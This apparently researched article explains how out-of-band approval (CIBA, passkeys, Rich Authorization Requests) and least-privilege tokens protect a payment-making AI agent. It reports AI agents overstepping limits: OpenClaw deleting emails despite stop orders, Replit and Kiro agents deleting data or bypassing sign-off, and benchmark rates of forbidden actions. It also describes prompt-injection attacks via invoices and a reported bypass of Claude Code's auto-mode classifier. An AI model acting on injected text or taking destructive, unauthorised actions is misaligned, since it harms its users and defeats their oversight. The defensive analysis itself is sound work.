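# Out-of-band authentication and least-privilege APIs as defences for autonomous AI applications

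## Agents, APIs and credentials

Out-of-band authentication and least-privilege API access limit the damage an autonomous AI application can do with its credentials. Out-of-band authentication sends approval requests to a person over a channel that the application cannot write to or reply through. Least-privilege access restricts the application's use of outside services, so that it has little to misuse if it is hijacked or makes a mistake. Both methods come from ordinary computer security, and neither depends on the AI model behaving well.

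An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from others. A bank's API might accept requests to list transactions or to make a payment. An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, and a *tool* is a function that reaches something outside the model, such as an inbox or a database. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of a model without tools as its hands, because the model lists the steps and the person opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email.

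Many developers now publish tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema listing the arguments it expects. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but it does not require this, and each developer decides how to design the interface.

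The tools available to AI agents increasingly take actions rather than only retrieve information. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 public MCP tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of downloads going to "action" tools, which change something in the outside world, rose from 27% to 65%. The number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because Stein had to assume that each installation of a server used every tool on it once, and could not observe whether an agent ever called them. The collection is also already small compared with that of *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which extracted more than a million tools, about eight times as many.

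### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a small company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, looks up each supplier in the accounting system and pays through the bank's API. It has a tool for each of these three tasks, and each tool uses a *token*, a digital credential that a program sends with an API request to show what its holder may do. A token's *scope* is the set of operations and resources it permits. The person who set up the agent was in a hurry and accepted broad scopes.

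| Tool | What the assistant uses it for | What the token behind it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Fetching invoices and their attachments | Reading, sending and deleting any mail in the mailbox |
| Look up supplier | Finding the supplier's record and the bank account on file | Reading and changing every record in the accounting system |
| Pay | Sending a transfer from the company's account | Transfers of any amount to any account |

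The mail and accounting tokens permit actions that none of the three tools can perform, including deleting mail and editing a supplier's bank details. A thief who copied those tokens from the assistant's machine could do both without using the tools.

### One payment, from request to transfer

On Monday the owner types a request to pay the invoices due this week. The host, an ordinary program around the model, puts that request and descriptions of the three tools into the model's context (the text from which the model works). The model then produces a *tool call*, which is one request to an outside service, consisting of an operation and its arguments. The first call is to read the inbox. The host sends it to the mail provider with the mail token and adds the invoice text it gets back to the context.

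The model produces a second call, to look up a supplier, and the supplier's record comes back in the same way. The third call has the operation "pay", and its arguments are an account number, an amount of €4,800 and a reference. The host attaches the bank token and sends the request, the bank moves the money, and a confirmation returns to the context, where it influences what the model does next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the same path for tool calls in general. It points out that the actor choosing the action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may be four separate parties.

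Before it moves the money, the bank's API checks that the token is genuine and in date, and that its scope covers a payment from this account. The API can also check that the request is well formed and that the account holds enough money. These checks serve both *authentication*, which establishes who is asking, and *authorisation*, which establishes what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), still a standard reference on access control, defines the two terms separately. For the invoice assistant, the bank correctly authenticates the company's software and correctly finds that it has authority to make transfers, but neither check establishes whether the owner wanted €4,800 to go to this account.

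The bank's API cannot determine whether a call resulted from the owner's instruction or from a line of text in an attachment. The owner's request, the emails and the model's reasons stay on the assistant's side, and in both cases the bank receives only an account number, an amount and a valid token. Surapani and colleagues write that with a static API key (a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it), the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an injected call. Tokens with scopes are an improvement, but an ordinary scope, such as permission to send email, does not specify the task, the recipient or the content. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision and never as the decision itself.

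### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The invoices come from outside the company, and anyone can send one. *Prompt injection* is text, in material the agent reads, that the model treats as an instruction. A sender could attach a file containing text that leads the invoice assistant's model to pay the sender's account instead of the supplier's.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the problem is hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so developers can prevent SQL injection with properly built queries that keep the two apart whatever the user types. A language model has no such separation.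 It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from the owner or from a stranger's invoice. Training and filters can make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. Designers should therefore plan for the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools and APIs, which for the invoice assistant includes access to the company's bank account.

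Long before language models, security engineers used the term *confused deputy* for a program that is led into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story behind the name, from a company that rented out time on its computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

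No check failed in this story. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority "stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, with no way to express which it was using for a given file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the list of sensitive files kept changing and some users had good reason to write in that directory. Hardy's preferred remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not direct that output to the billing file without holding a capability for it.

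The invoice assistant is in nearly the same position as the compiler. A sender with no right to the company's money supplies an account number, and the assistant has the authority to pay. Hardy could fix the compiler's problem by rebuilding the system to keep its two authorities separate, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends putting ordinary deterministic software around the model to limit what it can do when confusion occurs.

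The severity of the outcome depends on what else the agent can reach. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, repeats practitioners' warning about a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data the attacker wants and send it out. The invoice assistant has all three once someone connects it to the mailbox. Bad payments can also happen without an attacker. Stein cites agents in commercial use that deleted live databases by mistake. Similarly, a model that misreads a decimal point will send the wrong amount with a valid token.

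### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information, two of which matter most here. They offered the principles as warnings to the designer more than as absolute rules.

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the authority its current task needs. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The invoice assistant needs to read incoming invoices, read supplier records and pay suppliers the company already knows, so the company should remove the assistant's authority to send mail, edit records and pay strangers.

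Least privilege is hard to apply to agents in general because the task may not exist until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that a developer asks to comment on one issue in a software project. It needs permission only to open that issue and write in one comment box. If the developer next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then its context contains text from strangers that could distort any attempt to work them out. The invoice assistant is an easier case because it does much the same job every week, so the company can decide most of its permissions in advance.

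*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object for authority. For the assistant, each payment needs its own check, so permission to pay Monday's invoice does not carry over to Tuesday's. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If the company removes a supplier from its list on Monday night, a host that reuses Monday's result will still pay that supplier on Tuesday.

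Another principle on the list, *separation of privilege*, is the closest precursor to out-of-band approval. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident or deception is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is the bank safe-deposit box. An assistant that can make payments without separate approval lacks this protection.

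### In-band and out-of-band

Most people with an online bank account have used out-of-band authentication. A customer enters a transfer on the bank's website, and the bank then shows the payee and amount in its app on the customer's phone and waits for confirmation there. The website is the *in-band* channel, which carries the ordinary business, and the app is a separate, *out-of-band* channel. Malicious software in the customer's browser may be able to change the transfer, but it cannot confirm it on the phone.

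The second channel has to be independent of the first. Open Security Architecture's *SC-37 Out-of-band Channels*, which reproduces a control from a US government security catalogue, describes out-of-band channels as free of the in-band channel's vulnerabilities, so that compromising one does not compromise the other. A second channel that shares a password or a mailbox with the first does not meet that description. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to online services, allow both channels to end on the same device, provided that the device leaks nothing between them without the person's participation. The guidelines rule out email as the second channel, partly because a password alone may be enough to open a mailbox and partly because messages can be intercepted or rerouted.

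Email is also unsuitable for the invoice assistant because the assistant's own token can read and send mail in the company's mailbox, so it could read an approval request sent there and reply to it. The chat window where the owner gives instructions is no better, since the host program controls what appears in it. Both belong to the *agent's channel*, which is everything the agent can read or write, including its host machine and the credentials stored there. *Out-of-band approval* is a decision requested and given through a route outside that channel. NIST's rules are narrower, covering proof that the right person is present at a login. With an agent, that person must also decide about a particular action.

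Out-of-band approval checks that the owner agreed to the €4,800 payment, while least privilege limits how much the assistant could lose if every other safeguard failed, including the owner's attention. If an attachment has redirected the payment to a stranger's account, the owner can refuse it on the phone, but will send the money if they tap without reading the screen. A bank token that covers only known suppliers' accounts stops that transfer even if the owner approves it. The same token would still let the assistant pay a genuine supplier twice for one invoice, which the owner might notice when asked to approve the second payment.

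## Why a model cannot authorise its own actions

Telling an invoice assistant in its standing instructions to ask the owner before paying anyone new is a weak safeguard, because the rule and the owner's "yes" or "no" in the chat reach the model by the same route as the invoices. A company might still begin with this rule, which takes a minute to add and needs no new software.

### One stream of text

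A language model does not separate instructions from data, so it receives its standing instructions, the owner's requests, the chat so far and any tool results as one sequence of text.

The rule about new payees and the owner's "yes" are therefore both text in the sequence, and a stranger's invoice adds more text to it. The stranger could write that the rule has changed, or that the owner has already approved this supplier. The model may well ignore both claims, but that depends on how it weighs the different pieces of text, some of which the stranger wrote.

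Asking the model to double-check an action does not authorise it, because the second answer comes from the same context as the first. A check can authorise the action only if it compares the tool call with something the agent could not have written, such as a list of known suppliers held at the bank or the owner's answer on a phone. The account number and amount in a payment call are only a request, because the agent supplies them.

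David C relays a stricter proposal from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, the invoice assistant would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened a supplier's email, but it needs those emails to find out what to pay. With an outside check on payments, the company can let the same assistant read the emails and make the payments.

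### An inbox deleted without an attacker

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting emails anyway. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent it three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the machine and killed its processes. By then it had binned or archived hundreds of emails.

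Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was far larger and overfilled the model's context. OpenClaw deals with this by *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction. The instruction was text in the agent's channel, and the host program removed it during routine maintenance, without any attack on the agent.

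The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, and that it replied that it did and had broken the rule. This reply is poor evidence of what the context held during the deletions, because her question had just put the rule back into the context.

The agent then wrote the rule into its memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out, so the rule should not be lost that way again. But the agent can edit the file, and a model can still break a rule that is in its context.

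OpenClaw can also enforce approvals in ordinary code. Its security documentation describes an approval setting for commands on the host machine, which ties each approval to the exact request. The setting is off by default for a single trusted user, which the documentation calls a deliberate user-experience choice. Yue's agent was deleting mail by running commands, so if the setting was available to her in February, turning it on would have held the first deletion for her approval, regardless of what the summary had left out.

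An enforced rule also has to cover the credentials the agent holds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a freeze on changes that had not removed its ability to delete data. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with access inherited from an engineer. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The databases collect publicly reported cases, so they cannot show how common such failures are.

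### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often agents go beyond what their users asked for. It expands 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. Each task has a written contract that sets out the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that fall outside it. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and allows the agent to consult a forum. An agent that finds the right fix and also posts the user's code in a forum reply has completed the task but exceeded its authority.

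The test environment always allows the agent either to finish the task properly or to overstep. A simulated user answers questions and refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three *harnesses* (the host software around the model), for a total of 6,864 runs. A language model judged the results, and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 sampled runs about whether the agent had overstepped.

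Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. Across combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% with GLM 5.3. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), and it was similar among runs that completed the task (19.1%).

Ordinary pressures caused agents to overstep more often than attacks did. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version contained a malicious injection and the other an ordinary pressure, which could come from a file in the workspace or a message from another person. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% of runs with the ordinary pressure. Even a perfect attack detector would not have reduced the second figure.

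Models probably exceed their authorisation less often in everyday work than in the benchmark, because every benchmark task is based on a known failure and has a pressure built into it. Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised is therefore too strong. However, the benchmark may also miss some of the risk, because it counts only the forbidden actions listed in each contract and its tasks are short.

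Agents took a forbidden action in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The comparison cannot show that asking caused the improvement, because the agents chose when to ask, which they did in about a third of runs. Voluntary consultation did not reliably prevent forbidden actions, because nothing in the environment made an agent ask about a forbidden action or respect the user's answer.

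### Rules in the prompt and filters outside it

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) reports a May 2026 experiment that compared a written rule with outside enforcement. The experiment used a catalogue of 507 tools, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks meant to draw an agent in one domain into using another domain's tools. A quarter of the tasks name the forbidden operation, a quarter only imply it, a quarter claim special authority, for example by posing as the chief financial officer, and a quarter begin with a harmless request that prepares for a forbidden one.

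Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model had access to all the tools from both domains, with no guidance. In the second, the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, a program between the agent and the tools removed the forbidden ones from the list before the model received it, and checked each call in case the model named a hidden tool. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

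| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list worked well on Llama and badly on Qwen, a model of similar size. Claims of authority had the most effect on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. The last column is zero by design and would be zero for any model, because the agent has no way to call the forbidden tools.

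The first two columns probably overstate the danger, because the set-up forced the model to call a tool every time, so it could not refuse. Uppala later let the models choose freely on 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list in its prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The requests were different, so these figures do not replace those in the table, but they suggest that Haiku would often have declined if it could. Uppala also tried only one wording of the rule, on two small models and one of Anthropic's lighter ones, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

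Removing tools also has limits. On 140 ordinary, permitted requests, Llama succeeded slightly more often with the filter than with the written list (82.1% against 77.9%), but Qwen succeeded less often (48.6% against 60.7%), although the filter never refused a permitted call. More importantly, the zeros apply only to tools outside the agent's role. The invoice assistant needs its payment tool, so this kind of filter would leave the tool in place and let through a payment to a stranger's account.

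### Choosing the broader tool

An agent may also have two permitted ways to do the same job, one much more powerful than the other. To answer a question about tomorrow's meetings, it could use a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested which kind of tool models choose. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and checked that any of the six could complete the task. They also made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors, and gave the agent up to five turns.

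Six of the eleven models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Connection errors made even these three models use broad tools much more often. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The errors had nothing to do with permissions, and a third narrow tool was still untried after two errors, though a person might make the same switch.

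Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. Telling the models to prefer the least privileged tool, and to retry at the same level before moving up, reduced the problem, but less so once tools began to fail. General safety training did not carry over well to tool choice. AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege itself worked much better, cutting Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of broad tools from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

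That is a large improvement, and a company choosing between two models should prefer the one with this training. But the trained model still uses power it doesn't need in more than a quarter of scenarios. If the company never gives the agent the broad tool, that figure drops to zero, but a task that needs the broad tool will fail until someone grants it.

### Zero successes in 720 attacks

Most of the models in the last two studies are well behind the best ones now available, so a critic could reasonably argue that the problem is disappearing. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a separate classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack it with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had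 not seen, running each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

In auto mode, three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) resisted all 720 attempts. With auto mode off and no other safeguard, the average success rate was 0.09%. The attacks were strong enough to succeed 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on.

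These rates are very low. Every approval request also interrupts someone, and people who see many of them tend to approve without reading. The result is a good reason to interrupt people less often when an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse, as in much coding work, but a much weaker reason to rely on the model's judgement as the last check on a bank transfer.

Zero successes in the 720 attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But they were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4%. Attackers can also try many times, because sending an invoice costs almost nothing. At a success rate of 0.09% per attempt, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000).

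Those sums hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but attackers have good reason to look for others and need only one that works. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the test measured how well they transferred to newer models, not how well attacks tuned on those models would work. Twenty days after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, worked 80% of the time.

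The test also covered only deliberate attacks, and a model that strongly resists those can still do things its user did not authorise. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the three models that resisted every attack in the test. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, however, it took a forbidden action in 17.2% of runs with an injection and 25.1% of runs with an ordinary pressure. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues counted any forbidden action, including harmless ones, and had no classifier reviewing the calls.

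Finally, the zero comes from a model whose calls were checked by a second system, so it is a weak argument for removing checks. Anthropic warns in its announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk because it relies on classifiers, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Claims the model cannot verify

Even a future model that never mistook an attachment for an instruction would have to decide which statements to believe. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a factual claim that may be true. An agent that ignores all such claims will refuse genuine refunds, and one that accepts them will pay anyone who makes the claim.

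Their formal argument divides what an agent observes into verified evidence, *z*, and unverified information, *u*. Two different states of the world can produce the same *z* and *u*. In one, the department head approved the refund and the agent should pay it, while in the other, an attacker invented the approval and the agent should refuse. The agent can base its decision only on what it observes, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both states. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine refund with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. A more capable model has the same problem, because the information that would distinguish the two states is not in its context.

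The theorem does not prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment, because that depends on what the agent can verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict, but do not prove, that the ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy. They also list ways to resolve it, including cryptographically proving who sent a message, checking against outside records, and asking the user. Each covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

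For the invoice assistant, an answer from the owner's phone would distinguish the two states, since it would exist in only one of them. The program that releases the payment has to receive that answer directly. If the host pasted it into the model's context and left the decision to the model, the answer would be text that an invoice could imitate.

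## How approval reaches a person outside the agent's channel

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard published by the OpenID Foundation, can get the owner's answer to the bank without passing it through the assistant. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) is designed for people who deal with a business on one device and approve on another, such as a caller to a call centre or a customer paying at a shop till. Its examples do not include AI agents, but an assistant can use the same procedure to get approval to pay an invoice. RFC 9126, the number some vendors' pages give for CIBA, is a different standard called Pushed Authorization Requests.

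### One payment through CIBA

In CIBA, a *client* requests a token from an *OpenID provider*, which authenticates the user and issues the token. Here the client is the assistant's host program and the provider is the bank. The owner approves the request on an *authentication device*, usually a phone. The host registers with the bank in advance and proves its identity with each request.

Suppose the bank has also cancelled the assistant's old token, which allowed transfers to any account, and now requires a new token for each payment. Otherwise, the assistant could keep paying with the old token without asking anyone for approval.

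When the €4,800 invoice falls due, the host sends the bank a *backchannel request*, which goes directly from one program to the other and not through the owner's browser. It includes:

- a *user hint*, which identifies the owner, for example by a customer number or email address;
- a *scope*, which describes what the new token should permit, in this case making a payment;
- a *binding message*, an optional short text for the owner's phone to display;
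- a *requested expiry*, also optional, which is the number of seconds the host would like the request to stay open.

The bank checks the request and immediately returns a *request identifier*, a random string too long to guess, along with the number of seconds it is valid. This response shows only that the bank has accepted the request. The bank can instead reject the request, for example because it does not recognise the user or the binding message is unacceptable.

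The bank then contacts the owner, typically through its app. The owner proves who they are, perhaps with a fingerprint, and then approves or refuses. CIBA requires the bank to obtain this decision after authenticating them, so unlocking the app does not count as approval. None of this exchange passes through the assistant, so it never receives the owner's credentials.

The host gets the result in one of three ways, set when it registered. In *poll* mode it checks with the bank repeatedly, by default at most once every five seconds. In *ping* mode the bank sends it a notice containing the request identifier, and the host then collects the token. In *push* mode the bank sends the token itself. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, recommends ping for most agents because it is more efficient than polling during long tasks. Push needs more care because the host does not authenticate again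 to collect the token, so a wrongly registered address would deliver it to someone else.

| What the owner does | What the host receives | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Has not answered yet | A "pending" reply each time it polls; nothing in the other modes | The host waits |
| Approves | An access token | The host can pay, and cannot use the request identifier again |
| Refuses | An "access denied" error | The host has no token and cannot pay |
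| Lets the request expire | An "expired" error if it polls; possibly nothing in the other modes | The host cannot pay without a new request |

If the owner is asleep or has lost the phone, the payment does not go through, which is the safer way for an approval system to fail. However, CIBA does not limit how often a client may ask again after a refusal, so the bank should set a limit to keep repeated requests from wearing the owner down.

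CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted requests: a *user code*, which is a secret that the user gives the client for each request. It prevents a stranger who knows only the customer number from sending an approval request to the user's phone. The client must not store the code. A user code offers little protection against the assistant itself, because the user would type it into the chat, where a compromised host could store it.

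The bank also has to decide how much the approved token permits. CIBA lets the bank add a *refresh token*, which a client can use to obtain more access tokens later. The bank should omit the refresh token when the approval is for a single payment, because the assistant could otherwise use that approval to make later payments. Even the access token may be too broad if it carries only an ordinary payment scope.

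### Enrolling the owner's phone

CIBA assumes that the bank already has a way to reach the right person. It leaves the bank to handle *enrolment*, the step that links a phone to the owner's account. The owner typically installs the bank's app and proves their identity, then the app creates a cryptographic key on the phone that the bank can recognise later. From then on, the bank chooses where to send approval requests. A host can put a phone number in the user hint, but the bank should use it only to look up the customer, and then contact the phone on record.

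The agent must have no part in enrolling devices, because whoever controls an enrolled device can approve payments. An agent that could add a device could approve its own payments, and the bank would record each approval as valid. The agent must also have no part in any process that can replace a device, such as changing the phone number on file or recovering a locked account.

If the bank sends enrolment codes or recovery links by email, the invoice assistant can read them in the company's mailbox. The owner should therefore enrol the phone before connecting the assistant, and the bank should require approval on the existing phone before it adds another. This makes a lost phone harder to replace, because the owner needs a recovery route that the assistant cannot use, such as a visit to a branch.

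The bank must also check that the person who approves has authority over the account. With CIBA, the token belongs to the user who approved, so naming an accomplice in the request would not by itself give access to the company's money. A company that builds its own approval service could lose this protection if the service records that a request was approved but not who approved it.

### What a passkey signs

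The owner can prove their identity to the bank in several ways, some much safer around an agent than others. With a one-time code, the bank sends the owner a short number to type in. A *passkey* is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces passwords and codes. Passkeys are based on Web Authentication (WebAuthn), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard whose latest version became final on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

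At enrolment, the phone creates the two keys, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. To check later that the owner is present, the bank sends a *challenge*, a new random value. The phone asks for a fingerprint, face or PIN, then signs a block of data with the private key. Under WebAuthn, the signed data cover the challenge, the address of the site that requested the signature, and a flag recording whether the phone verified its user. The bank checks the signature with the public key, which cannot produce signatures.

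The host and the model can both read a one-time code typed into the assistant's chat, and the code works for whoever presents it first. A hijacked assistant could start a different payment and use the code to confirm it. A copied passkey signature would be far less useful, because the bank accepts a signature only for the challenge it has just sent. A signature made on a fake banking site also fails, because it covers the wrong address. The CADE Project's *W3C advances Web Authentication Level 3 for stronger browser-based sign-ins* explains that each credential belongs to the service that created it and does not work on unrelated ones.

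A passkey is useful for approval only if the agent cannot operate it. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices, so the key on the owner's phone may also be on the laptop where the agent runs. The laptop would normally still ask for a fingerprint or PIN, but a key that never leaves the phone is safer. Some companies are working on letting agents log in with passkeys. Such a passkey may be a good replacement for a shared password, but its signature does not show that a person was present, so the bank should not accept it as approval.

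Even on the owner's own phone, a passkey confirms who logged in and not what they intended, as White (2026) points out in *Authentication does not equal authorization*. The challenge the phone signs is normally a random number that includes neither the €4,800 amount nor the supplier's account, so the bank has to record which payment the challenge belongs to and show the owner that payment before asking for the signature.

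### Who writes the request

CIBA alone does not guarantee that the owner sees the real payment. The host supplies the binding message, which Fernandez and colleagues intended as a matching cue, such as a short random code that appears on both devices, rather than a description of the transaction. A driver paying at a petrol pump can compare the code on the pump with the code on the phone to avoid approving a request from someone else's pump.

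The owner of an unattended assistant may have no screen in front of them, and so no code to compare. If the code does appear in the chat, a match shows that the request came from this assistant, but a hijacked assistant's request would match too.

In WorkOS's guide for agent developers, the agent instead uses the field to send a readable message so that users "understand what they are approving". This is more helpful than a random code when the agent is working properly. But although the owner approves the payment out of band, the description they rely on still comes from the agent's channel, so a hijacked agent could name the usual supplier in the message and then pay a stranger. CIBA lets the client sign its request, which shows that nobody changed it on the way to the bank, but the client can also sign a false message.

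A companion standard called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396, published in 2023) offers part of the solution. It adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds structured data where a scope has only a short label. A client can include the field in a CIBA request. For the invoice, it might contain this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "amount": "4800.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
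    "payee_account": "(the full account number)",
    "reference": "Invoice 2291"
  }
]
```

The type determines which other fields are allowed, and the bank defines the types it accepts. The bank's app can build the approval screen from the amount and account in the request, without relying on the binding message. The bank can also attach the same details to the token, and its API can compare them with the payment call.

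The assistant still fills in these fields and could enter a stranger's account number, but the owner would see that number on the phone and could refuse. If the assistant instead entered the supplier's account to get approval, the token would not work for a payment to the stranger. Both protections depend on the bank displaying the details faithfully (a *trusted display*) and limiting the token to them (*action binding*).

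CIBA allows extra fields in a request but requires providers to ignore any they do not recognise. A bank that supports CIBA but not Rich Authorization Requests would therefore discard the payment details without reporting an error, and the owner would see only what the scope and binding message conveyed. The company needs to check that the bank supports both standards before combining them.

### Other ways to ask the owner

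Many services do not support CIBA, so developers use other routes. The table compares them by who controls the message, the reply and the screen.

| Route | Who writes the message | Who can reply | What produces the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA request in the bank's app | The bank, though it may include the agent's binding message | The holder of the enrolled phone | The bank's app |
| MCP URL mode | The tool's server writes the approval page | Anyone who can use a browser logged in as the owner | The owner's browser, which the host opens |
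| Email link | The service that sends the email | Anyone who can read the mailbox, unless the link leads to a further check | The mail program, then a web page |
| Button in a chat app | Whichever program posts it | Anyone with access to the owner's chat account | The chat app |
| Prompt on the agent's machine | The host | Any program that can control the machine | The host |

MCP's *elicitation* feature lets a tool's server ask the user for something while a call is in progress. *Elicitation* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes two modes. In *form mode*, the host displays a form and passes the answers back to the server, so everything the user enters goes through the agent's channel. The specification forbids servers from requesting passwords or payment credentials this way. In *URL mode*, the server supplies a web address, and the user deals with the server directly in a browser. Nate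 Barbettini, who helped write the proposal for URL mode, explains in *URL Elicitation deep dive* (2026) that the mode exists because some interactions are "too sensitive to be chat messages".

If the bank offered its payment tool through an MCP server, the assistant's payment call would return a link instead of a confirmation. The host must show the owner the full address and get consent before opening it. It must open the page so that neither the host nor the model can read the page or what the owner types. The owner approves or refuses the payment on the bank's page. The host reports to the bank's server that the owner "accepted", but this means only that the owner agreed to open the link. The host then repeats the payment call, and the server checks its own record to see whether the owner has finished. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed a separate completion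 notice that an earlier version had included.

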